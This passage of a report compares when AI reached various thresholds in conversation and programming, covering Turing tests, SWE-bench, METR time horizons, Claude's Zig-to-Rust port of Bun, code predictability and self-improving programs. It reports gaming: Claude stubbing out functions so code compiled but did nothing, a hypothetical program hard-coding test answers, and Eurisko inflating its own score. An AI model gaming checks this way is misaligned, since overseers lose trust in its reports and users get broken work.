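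In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and pick the person after at most five minutes. This prevented lenient interrogators from calling everyone human, as they can in a test with one partner at a time. Random guessing would be right half the time. In earlier tests of this kind, interrogators had identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

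In a study first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games played by 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human in 73% of its games, Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%, and ELIZA in 23%. They were therefore right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5, far below the 70% limit in Turing's prediction.

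Both successful models were told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. GPT-4.5 did not choose an equally convincing persona by itself. When Jones and Bergen gave it only some background facts and told it to convince the interrogator that it was human, the share of tests in which interrogators judged it human fell to 36%.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with a fixed time of 15 minutes. This time 205 people played 396 games, typically with 22 messages in each conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, and its successor, GPT-5, won 59% of its games. Llama 3.1 won 56% again, but the extra time helped people identify ELIZA, which dropped to 17%.

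The interrogators were not very hostile, however. In the five-minute games, 61% of conversations included small talk, and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or used known tricks for overriding a model's instructions, but few tried either. Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests could last for hours, use experts in AI or psychology, pay people for correct answers, or let them practice, any of which might help interrogators catch the machine. So far the result is strong evidence about ordinary people in short chats. *RogueAI* (2026) similarly says that models routinely pass in casual settings but that few researchers take this as robust evidence of intelligence.

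The same distinction divides opinion about a well-known question on the forecasting website Metaculus, which asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. One of the question's four conditions is a Turing test equivalent to the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* calls this the hardest condition because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail.

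*The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026), an article labeled as AI-generated, reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counts GPT-4.5 as having met the condition. A commenter in the forum discussion *Large language models pass the Turing test* said that the five-minute result was not enough, that Metaculus's stricter test is a much better sign of AGI, and that language models still struggled with business tasks an average person could do in five minutes. There is no general agreement that a machine has met the condition, and Jones and Bergen did not set out to reproduce the prize.

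Metaculus has a separate question about a "long, informed, adversarial" test, in which all the human participants try to stop the AI from passing. The required score is modest, since with five humans and one machine, the machine passes if at least half the judges pick a human as the most likely impostor. Even so, an undated list beside Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) gives May 2029 as the forecast of 175 people for the first pass.

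### Contest puzzles and real bugs

AI passed an average-human mark in programming before ChatGPT existed. In February 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaCode, which generated a huge number of candidate programs for each contest problem and filtered them by running tests. In online contests with more than 5,000 entrants, AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. Contest entrants are better at such puzzles than most people, and probably than many working programmers.

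Ordinary software was much harder. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, contains 2,294 real problems from 12 large Python projects. A model gets the project's code and a user's or developer's report of the problem, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Claude 2 could discuss bugs in fluent English and was the best model in the first trials, but it solved 45 of the problems, or 1.96%.

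By the end of 2025 the best models solved more than 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human programmers had checked. Scores on the subset are not directly comparable with scores on the full benchmark, because the checkers had removed many unfair problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the subset and concluded that it was no longer a good measure of programming ability, partly because frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

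That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. At worst, those tests would reject every solution that a programmer could reach from the problem description alone, and a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. A higher score might then partly reflect memory of the published answers, so nobody can tell from SWE-bench when models reached expert level. The benchmark is still good evidence of how far behind programming was in late 2023, because memory could only have raised Claude 2's score.

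In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the best student team solved 11. The judges wrote new problems and used hidden tests designed to break faulty programs. This is clearly expert-level performance, but the programs are short and come with a complete description of what they must do.

### How large a task a model can finish

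A contest score does not reveal how large a job a machine can take on. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the nonprofit testing organization METR, introduced a measure that does. METR pays skilled people to complete a task and uses their time as an estimate of its difficulty. It then has an AI attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

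probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and b determines how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, such as three-hour tasks for a model with a 12-hour horizon. Task length is the time the work takes a human, and the AI usually finishes several times faster.

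METR's 2025 paper put the horizon of o3, which OpenAI released that April, at about 110 minutes. It estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The newsletter Understanding AI gives figures of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026. That is roughly a 1,440-fold increase, or ten and a half doublings.

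Some of these doublings were much easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for the AIs. Almost four of the ten and a half doublings fall in that range. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger improvement than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

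METR has too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, it needs enough tasks that the model fails. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, only 31 took people eight hours or longer. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and one of METR's researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

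METR compares a model with a 12-hour horizon to a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, not to an employee who already knows it, because its human testers also start without that context. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers them so unrealistic that the results are almost no help in judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Naam is milder in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. He finds the capabilities impressive, but the tasks that AI can finish in real work are far shorter than in METR's tests. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

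These objections are a serious problem for forecasting jobs or an intelligence explosion, but less so for comparing AI programming ability in 2022 and 2026, because METR tested old and new models on the same kind of task. The improvement is too large to come from one flawed benchmark. But the measure is a better guide to well-defined programming tasks than to programming in general.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented new results and described them as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially while judgment lagged behind coding. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems,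 and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Earlier that month, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR had reported that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, so models can be very useful to researchers despite weak judgment.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

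The largest programming job in this record is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig in a year, and by 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Many of its bugs came from releasing a piece of memory too early, twice or never. Rust catches many such mistakes before a program runs, but Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to translate it.

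*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude did the rewrite between 3 and 14 May, with Jarred Sumner as the only engineer supervising. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express the Zig code's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for errors, and another made the corrections. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The Rust version later had about 780,000 lines, which would take ten hours to write at that speed, so most of the 11 days went into making the code work.

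At one point Sumner had about 16,000 compiler errors for Claude to fix. When asked to get everything to compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. Sumner changed the instructions and had the reviewing copies reject such workarounds. He spent most of the 11 days watching for problems like this. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original.

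Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that worked for both versions. Sumner merged the translation only after it passed every test, and he says that nobody skipped or deleted any. The new version still had 19 known faults that the old one lacked, all of which the team later fixed. One arose because the Zig code added a file to a list as part of a check. Rust removes checks of this type from the version that users get, so the program worked while developers were testing it but failed afterward because the file never reached the list.

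Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, has used the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy. Techzine's *Bun switches from Zig to Rust with Claude's help* reports admiration for the speed of the approach and strong criticism of it from Zig programmers.

The port is expert work in its size and speed. But Claude had a complete working program to imitate and an enormous set of tests, nearly ideal conditions for a machine that learns from quick experiments. The port is much weaker evidence that Claude could have designed Bun. Sumner had to decide that the translation was worth doing, choose the method, and notice when Claude was following his instructions in a useless way.

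### The dates side by side

The table uses the four thresholds from the beginning of the report. The date for working programmers is a rough judgment based on o3's horizon of nearly two hours and the rise in SWE-bench scores.

| Threshold | Conversation | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| First useful performance | 2020, GPT-3 | 2021, Codex in GitHub Copilot |
| Average human level | 2023 to 2025, from GPT-4's near miss to GPT-4.5's wins over real people | 2021 against a typical adult; 2022 against contest entrants; about 2025 against working programmers |
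| Expert level | No clear date, since Turing tests do not measure teaching or negotiation | September 2025 for contest puzzles; May 2026 for translating a large program with thorough tests |
| Reliable under adversarial testing | 2025 for five-minute chats with ordinary questioners, and 2026 for 15 minutes; not established for experts or for hours of questioning | September 2025 for short programs against hidden tests; not established for large software |

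Language models' conversation first became useful about a year before their programming did, which makes GPT-3 a counterexample to the strong forecast in Yudkowsky's email to Goertzel. Yudkowsky could object that GPT-3 did not really understand language, but a standard strict enough to exclude its conversation would also exclude Codex's early programming, and might leave neither ability to compare until years later.

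The average-human row can support either forecast. Codex programmed better than typical adults in 2021, while machines took until at least 2023 to match people in conversation. Against contest entrants, a harder comparison, programming still came first by about a year. If programming is measured against people who maintain large programs for a living, conversation probably came first, because GPT-4 could nearly pass for a person when the best model fixed 2% of real bugs.

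At expert level, programming has the better documented results. It may really have been ahead by 2025, or it may just be easier to test, since a contest judge can check a program in seconds and there is no equally quick test for a good teacher. Under adversarial testing, programming and conversation had partial successes within about a year of each other, and neither has yet been demonstrated at the most demanding level. The two abilities arrived close together at these levels, and their order may have reversed, but the evidence does not support the large lead for programming that Yudkowsky predicted.

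His *Plan to Singularity* was wrong on a more specific point, because it placed the self-optimizing compiler before programming by plain-language request. He expected that compiler to translate between programming languages, and the Bun port resembles that kind of translation. But Claude did the port from instructions in English, several years after Codex had begun turning English descriptions into short programs.

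In the same plan, the AI would have "all kinds of coding tricks" but be unable to hold a philosophical conversation. This was wrong by 2023 if such a conversation requires only fluency, since GPT-4 could discuss philosophy at length but could not handle large programs. If it requires judging philosophical arguments as well as people do, METR's results suggest that models still could not do it in November 2026, six months after one had translated half a million lines of code.

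Goertzel remarked in passing that coding is harder than talking. This fits the order in which the two abilities first became useful, but it fits later progress less well. He asked only for "acceptably communicative" language, which models reached between 2020 and 2023, before they could do much with large programs. His main forecast was about drastic self-rewriting, and none of these rows bear on it because neither contest puzzles nor the translation of Bun required a system to rewrite itself.

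## Whether programming skill needed human language

GPT-3 could talk before it could program, but perhaps only because its training text contained far more material for learning to converse than to program. A laboratory that collected only programs might have built a machine that could program but not converse. Yudkowsky's forecast implies such a machine was possible. Goertzel had reason to doubt it, because he thought programmers learn much of their craft from other people.

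People pass on the craft of programming through language, but also through the programs they write, which preserve their habits even for a reader who knows no English. There is good reason to think that a machine can learn to program without being taught English separately, but much less reason to think that it could have learned without human code.

### How predictable code is

A language model learns by predicting text, so it should learn code easily if code is easy to predict. Researchers measure predictability with entropy, the average surprise per token (a word, a symbol or a similar small piece of text). If a model gave a probability p to the token that actually came next, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. For a text of n tokens,

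entropy = −(1/n) × (log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + ... + log₂ pₙ)

Suppose a line of code begins `for (i = 0; i < 10;` and continues `i++)`. If a model gives `i` a probability of 1/4, `++` a probability of 1/2 and the closing bracket a probability of 1, the surprisals are 2, 1 and 0 bits. The entropy is their average, 1 bit per token. A word in a novel to which the model gave a probability of 1/256 would have a surprisal of 8 bits.

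In 2012, Abram Hindle and colleagues compared code with English in *On the Naturalness of Software*, using simple models that count how often each token follows the few tokens before it. They removed the comments from ten Java projects, trained a model on 90% of the lines in each project, and tested it on the rest. English measured just under 8 bits per token and Java below 2 bits in some cases, where fewer bits mean more predictable text.

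Other programming languages show the same pattern as Java. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2018) compared five programming languages and three human ones, using a counting model and a small neural network. The table gives the typical gap between each language and English.

| Language | Bits below English, counting model | Bits below English, neural network |
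|---|---|---|
| Java | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| C | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Ruby | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Clojure | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Haskell | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| German | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Spanish | 0.7 | under 0.1 |

All five programming languages were at least three bits easier for the neural network to predict than English, while German and Spanish were about as hard as English. A gap of three bits means that the model typically gives the right token eight times as much probability in code as in English.

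Some of this gap comes from grammar, since a programming language allows few choices at most points in a line. Casalnuovo and colleagues tried to remove that effect. In one test they deleted keywords, operators and punctuation from the code, and the equivalent small words from the English. In another they gave the models the full grammatical structure of both. Java was still more predictable than English. Programmers also repeat themselves where the grammar gives them a choice. They rarely write `1 + i` instead of `i + 1`, for example, and Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020) report that they generally settle on a few of the available forms.

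In *Natural Software Revisited* (2019), Rahman, Palani and Rigby found a much smaller difference. After they removed the syntax tokens, their code was only slightly more predictable than English. They also objected to comparing a single Java program with a collection of books ranging from Saint Augustine to Oscar Wilde. They found that English discussions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, were about as repetitive as the code. Casalnuovo and colleagues likewise found code-like repetition in legal and technical English, and in essays by learners of English.

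So code is easier to predict than English in general, but perhaps not much easier than English on an equally narrow subject. This modestly supports Yudkowsky's view that code is the easier subject. It also fits his expectation that a sense for code would rely on the habits of human programmers, since much of code's regularity comes from those habits and not from the machine.

Low entropy makes code easier to predict, but not necessarily easier to write correctly. A model is rewarded for guessing the author's next token, even when that token is a name that doesn't affect what the program does, yet a single unpredictable token can decide whether the program works. Code also connects distant passages more often than prose does. *Naturally!* (Sawant and Devanbu, 2021) gives the example of a variable declared at the top of a file and used 1,000 tokens later. Many models of the time could process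 only 512 tokens at once, so the declaration and the later use would not both fit in the input.

### The English inside programs

Sawant and Devanbu describe code as having two channels, one for telling the machine what to do and the other for telling human readers what the program is for, mostly through names and comments. Hindle and colleagues removed the comments but left the names, so the code they studied still contained a good deal of English.

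*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models rely on the names in working programs by replacing them with meaningless or misleading ones, which doesn't change what the programs do. One program played Minesweeper and used names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. GPT-4o recognized the game and explained its rules. Without the original names, it described the code line by line, as updates to a grid, and never identified the game.

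Across a set of such programs, GPT-4o's score for summarizing a whole class (a unit of related code) fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. DeepSeek V3's fell less, from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o also graded the summaries, so the exact scores may be somewhat unreliable. On contest programs, where half the names have two letters or fewer, GPT-4o's score fell only slightly, from 73.4 to 70.1. A contest solution usually follows a well-known method that is recognizable from the code's structure.

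The results of a test in which models predicted a program's output are harder for Yudkowsky to explain. The processor doesn't use the names in a program, and a model predicting the output shouldn't need them either. But on contest programs, removing the names lowered first-attempt accuracy from 85.4% to 71.2%. Le and colleagues think the names help models recall similar programs from training, which would let them answer without following the code.

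Yudkowsky expected an AI to think about code in its own concepts, and to benefit from not needing human ones. Language models rely on human words even where the words add no information to the code. That reliance comes from how they learned, though, since a machine that had never seen helpful names could not have come to depend on them.

### Starting from text or from nothing

OpenAI ran a more direct test while building Codex, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The researchers collected Python files from 54 million public repositories and filtered them down to 159 GB. They then compared training that started from GPT-3 with training that started from an untrained network. They expected starting from GPT-3 to give better results, because the exercises they planned to use were in English and GPT-3 was already good at English.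 It brought no improvement, but it did make training faster, so they used it for all their later models.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" suggests that the code collection may have been so large that the earlier reading no longer mattered. The paper mentions the comparison between models with and without that reading only in passing and gives no scores for it, so it is weak evidence for such an important point. But it agrees with another of the paper's results, in which concentrated training on code helped far more than size and broad reading. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had learned from a broad collection of text of which 8% was code, and it solved about 11% of the paper's programming exercises. A version of Codex with 300 million weights, a twentieth of the size, solved 13.2%.

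*Code Llama* (2023) qualifies this. Meta started from Llama 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, and trained it on 500 billion more, of which 85% was code. It also trained an identical network from scratch on the same 500 billion. By the end, the new network predicted its training data only as well as Code Llama had about halfway through, so starting from Llama 2 saved roughly 240 billion tokens of training. That is a substantial saving, although the comparison measures prediction and not working programs. Some of the benefit may have come from code rather than English, because Llama 2 had already seen 80 billion tokens of code.

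DeepMind pretrained AlphaCode on 715 GB of GitHub code in a dozen programming languages, with no separate text stage, and then trained it further on contest problems and their solutions. In a comparison of smaller versions, pretraining on all this code gave better results than pretraining on a general text collection that included some code, though the general collection was much better than no pretraining. AlphaCode reached the middle of the field in programming contests without first learning to hold a conversation. This is evidence against the view that a machine must master ordinary conversation before it can write a nontrivial program.

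The other usual route was to train a model on text first and code later. *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (2023) reports that CodeGen was trained first on a large body of mostly English text, then on code in six programming languages, and finally on Python alone. This order was convenient, since a company that already had a text model could get a programming model cheaply. The success of such models is therefore weak evidence that the order was necessary.

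Neither Codex nor AlphaCode shows that a machine can program without human language. One of the exercises for Codex asks, in English, for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions in a list, and a network that knew no English could not understand the task. The version of Codex trained from scratch must have learned its English from the Python files, where programmers describe their functions in ordinary sentences. If only a twentieth of the text in those files was English, that is about 8 GB, or 1.3 billion words at six characters each. That would be more than sixty times the 21 million words in the year of lessons Goertzel imagined for Novamente.

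*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) describes a purer case, CodeParrot, a model with at most 1.5 billion weights that learned only from Python code on GitHub. Even that code contains names and comments written by people, so models "trained only on code" have so far still learned from the written work of human programmers. None of these systems has therefore tested Goertzel's claim that learning would be far slower without it.

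### What code does for language

If code were a better foundation for thought than human language, a machine might do well to learn code first, even if its owners mainly wanted conversation. Developers began to suspect something like this when models trained partly on code seemed to reason better about other subjects. They pointed to code's consistency and to the way programs build large operations from small ones.

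*To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested the idea by pretraining 64 models. One was trained only on text, for 400 billion tokens. Another was trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. On 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language, the model that began with code scored 8.8% higher in relative terms, so if the text-only model scored 50, the code-first model would score about 54.

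The code-first model did worse than the text-only model on questions about general knowledge. A model that began with an even mixture of text and code beat the code-first model by 21% on these questions, but beat the text-only model by only 4.1%.

Aryabumi and colleagues also varied the share of code in the training data from none to all. Programming scores rose linearly with that share, and the model trained only on code scored highest. In these small models, adding ordinary text never helped programming enough to make up for the code it displaced. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that programming skill grows out of training on general text, although the models had at most 2.8 billion weights and the programming tests required only short functions.

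Later studies disagree about the benefit for reasoning. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pooled results from many existing models, puts the best share of code for language tasks at 15% to 25%. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Among models with a billion weights, more code went with worse scores on physical common sense (a correlation of −0.94 on one test) and somewhat better scores on social common sense (0.51). These correlations are based on only three shares of code, but a weakness in physical common sense is plausible because programs contain little about objects that fall or spill.

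The most careful of these experiments suggests that people had credited the wrong kind of training data. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) sorted a collection of 10 trillion tokens more strictly than their predecessors had. They counted as code only programs that can run on their own, without comments or explanations. They put pages that mix code with prose, such as tutorials and worked calculations, in a separate category. Aryabumi and colleagues had counted web formatting languages as code, although those files contain a lot of ordinary writing.

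Zhao and colleagues then removed the pure code, kept the mixed pages, and made up the difference with more of all the other data. Programming got worse, as expected, but mathematics improved. The model trained with pure code scored 14.38% lower across the mathematical tests than the model trained without it, and 22.64% lower on MATH, a set of hard competition problems. The two scored almost the same on easy arithmetic word problems. The total amount of training data was fixed, so part of the explanation is that code displaced data that was more useful for mathematics.

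On this evidence, text that explains its steps is what helps reasoning, whether or not it contains code. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a result that fits this reading. After a finished model received extra training on long worked solutions to programming problems, its score rose from 41.8% to 62.5% on graduate-level science questions and from 77.8% to 95.7% on a mathematics test. The solutions include reasoning in words before each answer, so the model was learning from written reasoning about code as well as from code.

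Training on mathematical writing, such as proofs and derivations, also improved programming, at least on contest problems. When Zhao and colleagues added such writing to the training mixture, scores on problems from Codeforces rose by 37.11%. This is consistent with Goertzel's remark that programmers need to know how to analyze a problem and turn it into a different one. The result doesn't contradict the straight line that Aryabumi and colleagues found, because completing a short function takes much less analysis than solving a contest problem.

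### Learning by running the code

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on quick experiments, the first of Yudkowsky's premises in 2002, rather than on what people wrote. In the exercise about adding odd numbers in even positions, for example, the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12, because 5 and 7 are odd and are in positions 0 and 2, counting from zero.

1. The training software gives the model the exercise and asks for, say, four programs.
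2. One program adds up all the odd numbers and gets 13. Another counts positions from one and gets 1. A third crashes. The fourth gets 12.
3. The software runs each program on several lists with known answers. A program that passes every test scores 1, and any other scores 0.
4. The average score is 1/4. In a common version of the method, the software subtracts this average, which leaves +3/4 for the correct program and −1/4 for each of the others.
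5. The software adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of the correct program become more probable and those of the failures less so.
6. It moves on to another exercise, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times.

No human has to read the programs, and the model needn't find the solution a human would have found. But the check is only as reliable as the tests. The exercise comes with three sample lists, and a program that recognizes those three and returns the printed answers would pass without doing any arithmetic. This is one reason to use many tests and hide some of them.

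An early version of the method, CodeRL (Le and colleagues), dates from 2022. By 2026 the method could substantially improve a model that already programmed well. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model called CodeThinker averaged 72.68% on three tests of reasoning about code after ordinary training on examples, and 82.57% after reinforcement learning. The final figure fell to 77.76% when half of the automatic tests were removed, so the model did better with access to more experiments, as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

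The method has a weakness at the start, because if every program in a round fails, they all have the average score and the model learns nothing. If a model has a 30% chance of success with each program, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, so it can learn from nearly every round. A model that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts would have a success in fewer than one round in a thousand. On OpenAI's exercises, GPT-3 was close to the second case and Codex was close to the first, because Codex had been trained on human code.

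Developers therefore train models on examples first and then have them learn by experiment. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026), for instance, describes a method that lets a model stop to reason in the middle of a line of code. The model learns from annotated samples first and then from tests. Yudkowsky was right that code is unusually easy to experiment with, but he did not foresee that an AI would need to imitate people before it could learn much from experiments.

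### Practice without human problems

Absolute Zero, which researchers at Tsinghua University and several other institutions published in May 2025, goes further toward a machine that teaches itself. The model invents its own exercises and solves them. It starts from a single example, a program that returns its input. A computer runs every new program to find the correct answer.

Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output, with one of them missing. If the program doubles a number and adds one, the model might be given the program and the input 3, and have to predict the output, 7. It might be given the program and the output 7, and have to find an input that produces it. Or it might be given several pairs of inputs and outputs, and have to write the program. The model also invents the exercises, and it gets a larger reward for those it seldom solves, but none for those it always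 or never solves. An exercise it solves once in four attempts earns a reward of 3/4. This pushes the model to invent exercises near the edge of its ability.

The researchers tried this on a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that had extra training on code. Its average on programming tests rose from 56.6% to 61.6%, and its average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the researchers' training used only small programs. The gains were smaller when they started from the ordinary version, without the extra training on code.

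The result is striking, but the name overstates it, because "Zero" refers only to the exercises. Qwen2.5 had already been trained on trillions of tokens of human text and code, it received its instructions in English, and it reasoned about its exercises largely in English. Its earlier training had already brought its programming score to 56.6, and practice added five points.

Meta's Code World Model, from September 2025, comes closest to what Yudkowsky proposed in 2000, which was to run each line of a program on many inputs. Meta ran large numbers of Python programs and recorded the value of every variable after each line. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, such a record shows the running total as 5, 5, 12 and 12. Meta trained the model on these records as text, to predict each new state from the code and the earlier states. Source code alone includes the line that adds to the total, but may never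 show the total changing.

Yudkowsky's proposal and Meta's model resemble each other in their material, but Yudkowsky wanted a separate sense that would work before the AI had any concepts. Meta used an ordinary language model with 32 billion weights, and introduced the execution records only after 8 trillion tokens of general pretraining. The model solved 53.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each, and 65.8% when it could make several attempts and choose among them. These are good scores for a model of its size in 2025, but they reflect all of its training, including reinforcement learning and practice at repairing software, so they do not measure how much the execution records contributed.

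Yudkowsky's related premise, that an AI is free to find its own solutions, however strange they look, has held up less well. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 functions by human programmers with functions that AI models wrote from the same descriptions. The AI versions were about half as long, with about half as many branches, and a statistical model could tell the two groups apart by style. But the AI code was more repetitive and formulaic than the human code, and seemed to keep closely to convention. The comparison is a little unfair, since the human functions came from mature projects and had probably grown as people found problems, but it shows no sign of an alien style.

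### A programmer without human examples

One system did learn a kind of programming without human programs to copy or any English. AlphaDev, which DeepMind described in 2023, wrote short sorting routines in processor instructions. It learned by reinforcement, with rewards for correct results and speed. Some of its routines were faster than those in a widely used C++ library, whose maintainers adopted them. This is very close to Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that works naturally in machine code.

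AlphaDev's task was also tiny. Its routines sort a handful of numbers in a few dozen instructions, and people had defined exactly what counted as success. Long before AlphaDev, Goertzel had pointed out how quickly the number of possible programs grows with their length. Nobody has shown that this kind of search can scale from a sorting routine to a program with thousands of parts.

Two experiments would separate the remaining possibilities. The cheaper one would train two large models on the same human-written programs, but the second model's copies would have their comments removed and every name replaced by a meaningless one. Both models would then be tested on problems stated as inputs and outputs, without any English. If the second model programmed as well as the first, human language would have added little to what the models learned from the code itself. Le and colleagues removed names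 only after training, when the models had already learned to rely on them.

The other experiment would remove human code as well. An untrained network would have to invent programs, run them and learn from the results, much as in Absolute Zero but without starting from Qwen2.5. Artificial data could make the start easier. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reviews work in which models learned first from simple rule-generated sequences and later from ordinary language. In one of those experiments, training a billion-weight model on sequences from formal languages helped more per token than training it on natural text. This is far from learning to program, but it suggests that some useful habits need not come from people.

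If such a network could win programming contests, with the problems translated into a formal notation, Yudkowsky would have been right that programming can develop without human language, and Goertzel wrong that it depends on human teachers. A failure would be harder to interpret, because it might mean that the task is impossible, or only that the search was too slow or the exercises badly chosen. Companies also have little reason to pay for the attempt, since human code is plentiful and their customers describe what they want in English.

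## Whether self-improvement proved harder than language

In the 2002 exchange, Goertzel called intelligent, goal-directed rewriting of one's own code "a very hard problem", harder than mastering human language. Yudkowsky found this "extremely odd", since code is much easier to experiment with. The best evidence on who was right comes from programs designed to improve themselves, which a few researchers have built or proposed since around 1980. These programs differ in what they could change and in who judged whether a change was an improvement.

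### Eurisko's rules of thumb

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the American researcher Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko, the program Yudkowsky cited in 1999. Lenat's previous program, AM, explored mathematics with about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as examining extreme cases of any interesting idea. AM rediscovered prime numbers but eventually stopped making new discoveries. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which worked better for the simple sets AM started with than for the numbers it reached later.

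Eurisko could use one heuristic to revise another because it stored heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on. Each heuristic was a record with separate entries for its condition, its action and its numerical worth. For example, the rule "add armor" might help in 3 out of 40 warship designs. A second rule, which narrows the condition of any heuristic that is only occasionally useful, might change the first to "add armor if the ship is slow". If the narrower rule helps more often, its worth rises and Eurisko uses it more.

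In 1981 Lenat entered a tournament in which players designed fleets for imaginary space battles. Eurisko had simulated many battles, and its slow, heavily armored fleet won. Eurisko won again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the rules. The program ran overnight, but in the morning Lenat went through the results and threw out the bad ideas. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory.

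Eurisko also needed a human judge because its own measure of worth was easy to corrupt. One heuristic earned a high worth by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat did not release the code at the time, so other researchers could not check how much of Eurisko's success depended on his choices.

Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained why AM had succeeded. Short programs in Lisp, AM's language, happen to correspond closely to mathematical ideas, so a small change to one often produced another meaningful idea, but a small change to a long heuristic mostly produced nonsense. Eurisko's separate entries reduced this problem without removing it. A program can therefore have complete access to its own rules and still seldom find a useful change. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a computer everyday knowledge by hand, because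 he had come to think that a machine must know a great deal before it can learn much by itself.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003) criticized Lenat's self-modifying learner as "human-assisted, non-autonomous". He designed a machine that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically, without a human judge, that the rewrite was worthwhile.

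The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the rewards it is supposed to collect. Its utility is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life, at time T:

u = E[r(now) + ... + r(T)]

The search program looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now gives a higher u than not switching. When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof search.

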